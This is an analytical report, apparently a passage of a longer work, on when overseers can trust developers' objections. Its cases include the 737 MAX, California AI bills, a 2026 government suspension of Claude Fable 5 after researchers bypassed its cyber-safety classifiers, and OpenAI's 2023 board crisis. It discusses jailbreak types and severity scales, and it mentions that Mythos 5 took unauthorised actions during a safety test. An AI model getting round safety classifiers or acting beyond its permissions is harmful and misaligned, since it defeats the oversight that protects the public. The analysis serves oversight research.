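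The Boeing 737 MAX shows how even an expert regulator can fail if it relies on the manufacturer for its facts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a signal from one sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

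A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason to play down the changes. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

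After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency then made a serious mistake of its own by letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Relying this heavily on the company being regulated can also lead to regulatory capture.

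In April 2010, European authorities closed much of the continent's airspace because of ash from an Icelandic volcano, under a rule that aircraft should avoid ash altogether. Airlines, which were losing large sums of money, called the rule too strict. Several ran test flights, found no damage and published the results. Within a week, regulators replaced the rule with limits on how much ash aircraft could fly through, and flights resumed. The airlines were probably right that a total ban went too far, though a handful of flights couldn't prove that every route was safe. A study published the following year found the ash unusually sharp and abrasive, and concluded that the authorities had good reason to worry.

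Tobacco and the MAX are famous because they went so badly, and products that manufacturers correctly called safe get less attention. We therefore can't use the famous cases to estimate how often companies are wrong about safety. When an overseer has reason to doubt a developer, the developer can follow the example of the airlines, which ran tests, let the regulators see the results and kept their commercial flights on the ground until the rule changed.

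### Predictions about California's laws

AI developers made their best-known predictions about regulation in 2024, when California was considering a bill called SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them for breaches that led to serious harm.

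Meta said the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI warned that the amended bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The same day, Anthropic, which had objected to an early version, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign, most of them against their employers' position. People with similar expertise, some with the same employer, disagreed about what the bill would do, so we can't tell who was right from their expertise alone.

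Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so nobody will ever know whether engineers would have left, and supporters can't claim that the bill would have prevented a disaster.

Newsom and others complained that a rule based on size and cost might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. This criticism got a partial test that December, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3. The model competed with leading American models, and DeepSeek said its final training run had cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research, and V3 was not shown to be dangerous, but the release suggests that a $100 million threshold would have missed some very capable models.

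A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and is California's current disclosure law. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports, which are usually due within 15 days, and large developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Companies went on releasing frontier models, and Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, completed its record share sale in November. The law has not driven the industry out of California so far.

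OpenAI and Meta may still have been right about SB 1047, because their warnings concerned duties and lawsuits that SB 53 mostly leaves out. SB 53 may also have been cheap to comply with because it changed little. The big developers were already publishing safety frameworks before it passed, and if, as thezvi says, Anthropic keeps a separate framework for its own use, the one it wrote for California may not have affected its decisions much. Nobody seems to have published a proper before-and-after study of what compliance has cost or whether it has prevented any harm.

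### Data that would settle the question

To judge how much a developer's objection is worth, an overseer needs to know how often the developer objects to mistaken orders and how often it objects to sound ones. Nobody has either figure for any AI company. A public register could supply both if it recorded every order, the developer's exact claim about any order it disputed, and a date for checking that claim. The register would have to include orders that developers accepted without objecting, because neither rate can be calculated from objections alone.

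A firm's record of objections wouldn't have to be very long. If the firm objected to 90% of mistaken orders and 20% of sound ones, about ten orders of each kind would probably be enough to distinguish it from a firm that objects at random. If it objected to 95% of mistaken orders and 90% of sound ones, it would take more than 400 of each to show that it objects to mistaken orders more often, and the overseer would have stopped listening to its objections by then.

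Deciding which orders were mistaken is harder, because a blocked release leaves no results to examine. But an overseer may later lift an order and let the same model back unchanged, or a rival may release a model with the same abilities, and researchers can then watch for the harm the overseer predicted. This test is rough, because attackers may need months to learn how to use a model and some victims never discover what harmed them. Claims about jailbreaks can be tested more quickly. An independent laboratory could run the disputed prompts on the withdrawn model and on models already on sale, without knowing which is which, and report whether the withdrawn one gives an attacker anything new. Some of Anthropic's claims about Claude Fable 5 could be tested this way.

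Somebody has to arrange all this before the dispute starts. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules and found that only a few supported any conclusion about a rule's total cost. For the rest, usually nobody had collected the data. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms had complied in substantially different ways from those EPA expected. The paper recommends that agencies decide, when they adopt a rule, what they will measure. For an AI release, officials could name in the order the harm they expect and the test that would show them to be wrong, and could require the developer to answer in the same terms.

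## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: a technical objection put to the test

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter that made the company withdraw its newest models gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic's technical objection was that people could already do with other models whatever the reported flaw let them do with Claude Fable 5. No outside laboratory is known to have published a check of this claim during the suspension or since.

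### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with extra protection against misuse by hackers. Much of that protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering if a request looks dangerous. In its own apps, Anthropic passed blocked requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

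Anthropic (2026) wrote in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, that Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Fable had the same skills, but classifiers restricted their use. Anthropic judged that breaking these cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

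Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past them within about two days. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, gives the fullest account of what happened next, relying partly on two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

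On Friday 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time the company received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

*Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the Commerce Department met on Monday 15 June, while more than 100 security experts were asking the government to reverse the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

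### Two accounts of the calls

Officials and people close to Anthropic give very different accounts of Friday's calls. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* repeats both from Politico, whose sources were mostly unnamed.

| | White House officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching Dario Amodei | Someone told them he was at a wellness retreat | "Absolutely false": he joined about 75 minutes after the first contact, and other executives were available meanwhile |
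| What officials wanted | A voluntary withdrawal | A withdrawal within 90 minutes |
| How they asked | By "begging them for hours to work with us" | "There was never any begging", or even asking |
| The evidence | The National Security Agency (NSA) saw enough to suggest a serious vulnerability | Officials gave no details of the threat |
| The order | "A last resort" | The result of a misunderstanding |

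The two versions may be easier to reconcile than they look. Anthropic's side puts the first contact at around noon. If that was noon in Washington, Amodei joined at about 1:15 p.m., four hours before the order arrived, which left time for both lengthy persuasion and a 90-minute deadline. If it was noon in California, he joined only about an hour before the order, and officials could have spent "hours" begging only if they were also pleading with other executives. NDTV describes an effort of about 24 hours to get the model withdrawn, but that seems to include the time officials spent talking to each other.

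In both accounts, Anthropic turned down officials' first request to take the models down, and within a few hours obeyed an order to do so. "Refusal" may be too strong a word for what Anthropic did in 90 minutes while its chief executive was on the phone arguing, and the request had no legal force. But if officials had been right about the danger, the public would have been exposed to it all afternoon. Anthropic could have offered to switch Fable off for the weekend while both sides reviewed Amazon's report, but neither account mentions such an offer.

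Anthropic complied fully with the order and went beyond it, since the order covered only foreign nationals. The company also said publicly that it disagreed. In this report's terms, its public disagreement was an objection, the mildest form of resistance.

Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. This is a fair criticism of the government, but Amazon had already told Anthropic about the flaw, and by that evening the company had read a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It still did not know why the government thought the flaw was dangerous.

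### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic accepts that Amazon's technique got Fable to do something its safeguards were set to block. The dispute is about how much that mattered.

On the calls, Amodei argued that the flaw was narrow. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, explains the usual distinction. A universal jailbreak gets forbidden answers to many different requests, sometimes on unrelated subjects, while a narrow one works for only one or a few. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

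A narrow jailbreak can still be very harmful, for example if it reliably gave people a way to shut down one hospital system. A universal jailbreak of a weak model, on the other hand, might only produce bad language and instructions from an old textbook. An overseer needs to know what a jailbreak lets people do as well as how many kinds of request it works for.

Anthropic's second argument deals with this. The company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that dangerous ones would be less likely to slip through. A user can therefore get past the classifiers without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic calls the harmless requests it blocks the "safety margin", and says that Amazon's technique got only those requests through.

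The explanation is plausible, but it relies on Anthropic to say where the margin ends. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should stop. The list rates finding flaws that other tools can also find as low-risk, and most of Amazon's results fit that category. It rates exploit development as high-risk, and in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic describes everything the technique produced as routine defensive work. That may be right, because defenders also need to demonstrate a flaw to confirm that a repair worked. Still, a reader of the list could reasonably consider this result high-risk.

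The government's case is strongest when judged by what officials knew that Friday. Anthropic had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public without safeguards. Within about two days of the release, researchers at a company with a large stake in Anthropic had got past those safeguards. The NSA reportedly thought the problem serious, and nobody could be sure what else the technique would make possible. An unnecessary suspension would inconvenience many people, but that harm was smaller than the harm of waiting if the model then helped someone break into a bank.

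There was also earlier evidence that determined experts could defeat the safeguards. CNAS, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS doesn't call the jailbreak universal, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal one. But it makes "extremely difficult" sound optimistic, even though AISI's specialists are much better at jailbreaking than most criminals.

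Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer. The warning would be about right if any jailbreak justified a recall, since CNAS agrees that no model is immune. But the government could have been applying a narrower rule, that a model with exceptional hacking skills must be withdrawn if someone bypasses the safeguards on those skills. CNAS reports that in April AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the government issued no such order then. Officials could defend the difference by saying that GPT-5.5 was less capable, as Anthropic also says.

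### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic published its results on 30 June. It said that many less capable models could find the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report, and named Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 as examples. It then tried to reproduce the one exploit demonstration, and every other model it tested succeeded. It named eight of these, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

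This is much better than a bare assurance. Three of the eight models belong to other companies, so anyone with Amazon's report and ordinary accounts could repeat most of the test in a day or two, and Anthropic would be embarrassed if GPT-5.5 failed. The company also made the main claim on the night of the order, before it had reached a settlement with the government.

Anthropic said on 12 June that other models could find the flaws without a jailbreak, but it didn't say whether they also produced the exploit demonstration without one. If GPT-5.5 also had to be jailbroken to produce it, the demonstration shows only that two companies' safeguards had failed.

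There is a bigger gap between the examples and the technique. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Amazon's researchers used software with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Those materials suit a quick test of safeguards, but they are a poor guide to the most a model can do, because a weaker model could also succeed on such easy tasks.

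Officials needed to know whether the same technique would release skills that only the Mythos model has. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which describes the results with Amazon's examples. The same may be true of harder examples, because the classifiers might have detected a more dangerous task and intervened, but Anthropic has published no test of this.

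On the public evidence, then, Anthropic was probably right that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. It hasn't shown that the technique was harmless.

### Who else has looked

Moussouris is the most useful outside witness. She runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of security flaws, and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic gave her the report. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she said Anthropic wasn't paying her. She described what Fable had done as ordinary defensive work and called the order "heavy-handed and hasty".

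She didn't support Anthropic on every point. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed any risk from attackers using it. The first is a technical finding that helps the government a little. The second is a judgement about how much risk to accept, on which a security expert has relevant experience but no special authority. She has given no sign of having tested the model herself, and Anthropic chose her as a reader.

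She also predicted in mid-June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, as Anthropic had blocked it almost completely within about two weeks. But she seems to have been right about the harm to defenders, because Anthropic admitted that the repair interfered with ordinary coding work.

The experts' open letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris herself says her colleagues hadn't read the report. Their extensive knowledge of other models from daily use is relevant, but they relied on her, Anthropic or the press for the report's contents. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely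 good". They also pointed out that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which had similar abilities.

This defence contradicts Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model". If the letter is right, Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of its model, and there was less to protect. If Anthropic is right, a failure of Fable's safeguards could have been more serious than the signatories thought.

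Support for the government's view comes mainly from people who haven't shown their evidence. The NSA's assessment is known only from what officials told reporters. Amazon hasn't published its report or a full account of its own. A spokesperson told Wired that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. As an investor, Amazon had a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in Fable, so its warning deserves some weight. But if Nolan's sources are right that Jassy was worried about every leading model, he may not have been asking officials to act against Fable in particular.

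CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable. At least one researcher publicly made a separate jailbreak claim, but Anthropic replied that his demonstration hadn't bypassed the classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* accurately describes Amazon's technique as eliciting abilities that Fable was not supposed to provide, but this description doesn't establish how dangerous those abilities were. No independent researcher is publicly known to have read Amazon's report and then defended the order.

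The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, was best placed to settle the matter. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats this but attributes it to Anthropic, and CAISI has made no known statement of its own. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement confirms that an examination took place, but not what the examiners found.

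If CAISI did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its parent department suspended a model that the department's own experts thought was well protected. The order could still have been right, because very strong safeguards can have a flaw. CAISI has found such flaws before. In an earlier post about its work with CAISI and AISI, Anthropic described how government testers discovered universal jailbreaks in its safeguards and helped improve them.

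### Why the repair proves neither side right

Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter aimed at one technique.

Officials can say this vindicates them. They had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had answered that the flaw was minor and that perfect protection was impossible. Under pressure, it then took less than three weeks to find a repair that worked nearly every time. Without the order, it might have taken longer or not bothered.

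Anthropic can argue that officials can't have thought the model itself too dangerous to release, because the same underlying model came back with one more filter. It can also point out that companies routinely add filters while their products stay on sale. By its account, the new filter blocks something harmless and causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. In July Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

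Both readings remain possible, because a sensible company would fix a serious flaw, and would also fix a trivial one if it had to do so to get its product back. Fable came back changed, so its return couldn't show whether the harm that officials feared would have happened without the changes.

Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts the 99% figure is based on, or how well the filter copes with variations on the technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic replies that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and a hundred attempts from one account should be fairly conspicuous. There is no published figure for the extra false alarms, so outsiders can't yet weigh them against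 the benefit of the repair.

### A severity scale drafted by a developer

Much of this argument happened because nobody had agreed beforehand what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available (capability gain)
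- how many different kinds of attack it helps with (breadth)
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack (ease of weaponization)
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it (discoverability)

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. People using the scale can raise the level if they think the formula has underestimated the danger, but they can't lower it.

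If the capability gain is zero, the scores are not added and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy and well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have received a high score, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

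This rule makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw a model, because taking Fable away from attackers achieves very little if they can do the same thing with Kimi. But it also formalizes the argument Anthropic made in June. If Anthropic's tests of the other models were right, Amazon's jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, and the ease that Moussouris noticed would not count.

The rule could also fail badly when companies release similar models at about the same time. Suppose three companies each sell a model that will write the same dangerous exploit when jailbroken. Each can cite the other two and say that its own jailbreak adds nothing. All three report CJS-0, although together they have made the exploit easy to get. Comparing a jailbroken model only with what other tools do *without* a jailbreak would partly fix this. Testers should also score the hardest task the technique can unlock, not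 just the examples in the first report.

CNAS has proposed a rival scale, also with four parts. Two of them, universality and diffusion, largely match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. The third, "unlocks", covers how dangerous the released content is and whether people could get it elsewhere. The fourth, depth, covers whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Unlike Anthropic, CNAS doesn't end the assessment when the content is already available. The main difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to do the scoring, by reproducing each jailbreak, testing it on other companies' models and assessing its severity.

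That seems the better arrangement. It was reasonable for a developer to write the first draft, since few other people know enough about jailbreaks to do so, and it published the draft and asked for criticism. An international association of security teams already maintains CVSS, the common scale that security professionals use for ordinary software flaws. Amazon helped draft the new scale, which is mildly reassuring because Amazon raised the alarm in June. But Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Google sell AI products of their own. If these companies write the scale and each also scores the jailbreaks of its own models, officials will have little reason to trust a score of zero.

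The scale doesn't set the point at which a government may stop a release. Anthropic has promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. An overseer would want to intervene well before that, so it would have to decide for itself which level justifies a repair, a restriction or a recall. Ideally, it would tell developers in advance.

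### What Anthropic promised in return

Under the settlement, as Lutnick described it, Anthropic agreed to search its models for security risks and deal with any it found, to tell officials when it saw malicious use, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed. Before the company releases a model that substantially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, it will give selected parts of the government early access to the model and its safeguards, with engineers available to help. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks quickly and let them test the fixes. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry-wide standard.

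Giving officials access to the safeguards as well as the model is valuable because they could then test whether a jailbreak releases anything new. But early access wouldn't necessarily have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Amazon's researchers still found a flaw within days. The promise to share jailbreaks quickly might have helped more, since officials would have heard about the flaw from Anthropic, along with its test results, instead of from Jassy.

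The promises are also limited to the American government. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September Anthropic withheld its latest model from British testers before release. This broke no promise, and the company may have had safety reasons, since it had already paused some outside cyber evaluations after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during an AISI test. But a developer that wants outsiders to believe its technical claims can't easily do without a tester as capable as AISI, which had jailbroken Fable within hours.

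### Evidence that would settle it

An independent laboratory could still find out who was right, because Anthropic presumably has the June version of Fable with its original classifiers. In a blind comparison, the laboratory would try Amazon's technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 can't. It could publish the success rates and keep the prompts secret. If the technique never got Fable to do better than the other models, Anthropic's objection was sound. If it sometimes unlocked the full capabilities of Mythos, the government was right to want the model fixed or withdrawn, even though Amazon's own examples were harmless.

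CAISI may already have run a test like this. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old safeguards, so publishing even a one-page summary would show whether it agreed with Anthropic about the danger or only about the general strength of the safeguards. The NSA could say whether it tried the technique on harder tasks or only read Amazon's report, without revealing its methods.

Amazon's report would show whether its researchers warned of a serious danger or described a small failure that came to sound more alarming as the account passed from Jassy to Bessent and on to the White House. Notes of Friday's calls would show whether officials asked for a fix before they set the deadline, and what Amodei offered.

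Fable's usage records from 9 to 12 June could also show whether anyone had used the technique in a real attack, though finding no attacks in three days wouldn't prove much. Anthropic's policy was to keep that data for 30 days, so the records were probably gone by mid-July unless someone preserved them.

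## Whether a board can overrule the managers it oversees

A board can in theory stop any release, but only if it hears about the release in time and the managers obey. Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, learned from screenshots on Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered her testimony in court. The board's power also matters in disputes with regulators, because a developer that resists an outside order may say that its own directors have already checked the model. That claim is worth little if the directors couldn't have stopped the release.

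### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information.

In the basic model, a board (the principal) and a manager (the agent) choose among several projects. Some would be disastrous, so neither will pick one without information. Both can investigate what the projects are worth. If the board finds out, it picks the one it likes best. If only the manager finds out, he recommends his own favourite, and the board accepts it because it expects his choice to be better than doing nothing.

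Even when the board has all the formal authority, the manager makes the decision in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases, where *E* is the chance that the board becomes informed and *e* is the chance that the manager does. If the manager is informed 90% of the time and the board 20%, the manager decides in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases. The board decides in 20%, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to act.

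A board can take back control by investigating more, but the manager then has less reason to look for good projects, because the board will overrule him more often. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates gain real authority when, among other conditions, their superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent. Both conditions apply to part-time directors of a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

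In the model, nothing happens until the board agrees. But at OpenAI in 2022, managers could launch a product without asking the board, which had no decision to make if it wasn't told. When a release needs the board's approval, directors who know too little can refuse to approve it until they learn more. A board that learns of a release late can still order a withdrawal, but withdrawing a popular product is much harder than delaying its release, and ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

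### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had more formal power than most boards. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this structure depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed.

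In November 2023 the board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat.

- Friday 17 November: Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
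- Saturday 18 November: Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything connected with finance or safety. Investors, including Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return.
- Sunday 19 November: Talks about his return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Murati and Sutskever signed it. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".
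- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, joined him.

People still disagree about how hard Microsoft pushed. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Field and Lopatto (2026) quote him as wanting to "hang onto the band", whether its members worked at OpenAI or Microsoft.

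Nadella may well not have demanded anything, but he didn't need to, because Microsoft's offer of a job to everyone let the employees threaten to leave without risking unemployment. The directors could no longer assume that most of them were bluffing.

### Why the employees wanted him back

In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had never backed up their accusation, despite many requests for specific facts, and were not competent to oversee OpenAI. They also claimed the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalls Toner saying something to that effect. She had a point in principle, since the mission was to benefit humanity, not to preserve OpenAI. But people who had spent years building the company could reasonably see such a statement as a reason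 to want different directors.

The employees also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Long-serving staff could receive very large sums. Josh Achiam, who joined as an intern in 2017, has sold more than $10 million worth of his shares, according to Lopatto and Field (2026).

Money is only part of the explanation. Murati signed the letter asking for Altman's return, though she later testified that he had undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). She said she was "concerned about the company completely blowing up" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). An employee who cared only about safety could have signed for a similar reason, because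 if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same models at an ordinary company with no nonprofit board above it.

Sutskever's motives are harder to explain by money. His stake in OpenAI was already valuable in 2023, when he put it at risk by voting to dismiss Altman. By the time of the trial it was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He changed sides three days after the vote, but in court he stood by his part in the decision.

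Nobody seriously disputed the directors' right to dismiss Altman, but the directors lost because the people who could build and run the models would not work for them. A manager whose staff will leave with him can overrule a board even if it knows everything he knows. Aghion and Tirole's basic model, which focuses on information, leaves out this second source of real authority.

### What the directors were told about releases

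Robertson and Lopatto report Toner's testimony that the board dismissed Altman over a "pattern of behavior", including problems with "honesty and candor", rather than any one action. The board did not dismiss him for releasing a particular model, so the crisis tested whether a board could remove a chief executive, which is a larger step than stopping a release.

Releases did come up in the evidence, mainly as examples of what the board had not been told. Toner said she wasn't surprised to be left out of the ChatGPT launch because she was used to the board being uninformed, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley also testified that Altman had not informed the board about the launch, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance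 of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Her testimony in his lawsuit would therefore deserve little weight on its own, but Toner had given the same account publicly in 2024, before any trial.

Other complaints concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models before release. Keach Hagey describes them in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman:

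- In late 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The outside directors learned of this from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor.
- In 2023, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. The company's top lawyer told her he had said no such thing.

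If these accounts are accurate, the problem was serious even if all the models were harmless. The directors depended on the safety board's review to know whether a release was safe, and they couldn't rely on what Altman said about the review.

Altman's side has a reasonable answer on ChatGPT. Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model already available for more than eight months. Few people at the company expected it to become famous, and directors don't normally approve every new interface to an existing product. In March 2024 Altman apologised for how he had dealt with a director who he believed was harming OpenAI, presumably Toner, and said he should have shown "more grace and care". Fortune (2026) reports that at the trial he rebutted the criticism of his leadership. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled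 people in business, he answered, "I do not think so", according to Hairsine.

The new board could also cite an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people, examined more than 30,000 documents and reported in March 2024. It concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development, had led to Altman's dismissal. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the old directors had moved too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI published only a summary, and the directors who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Even so, the findings did not entirely favor him, since they confirmed that the old board was entitled to dismiss him.

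The directors relied on two of Altman's subordinates, Sutskever and Murati, even to judge Altman himself, a weakness that closely fits Aghion and Tirole's theory. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In his deposition he said that most of its screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. When Murati and Sutskever both signed the employees' letter, the board lost its main sources as well as their support.

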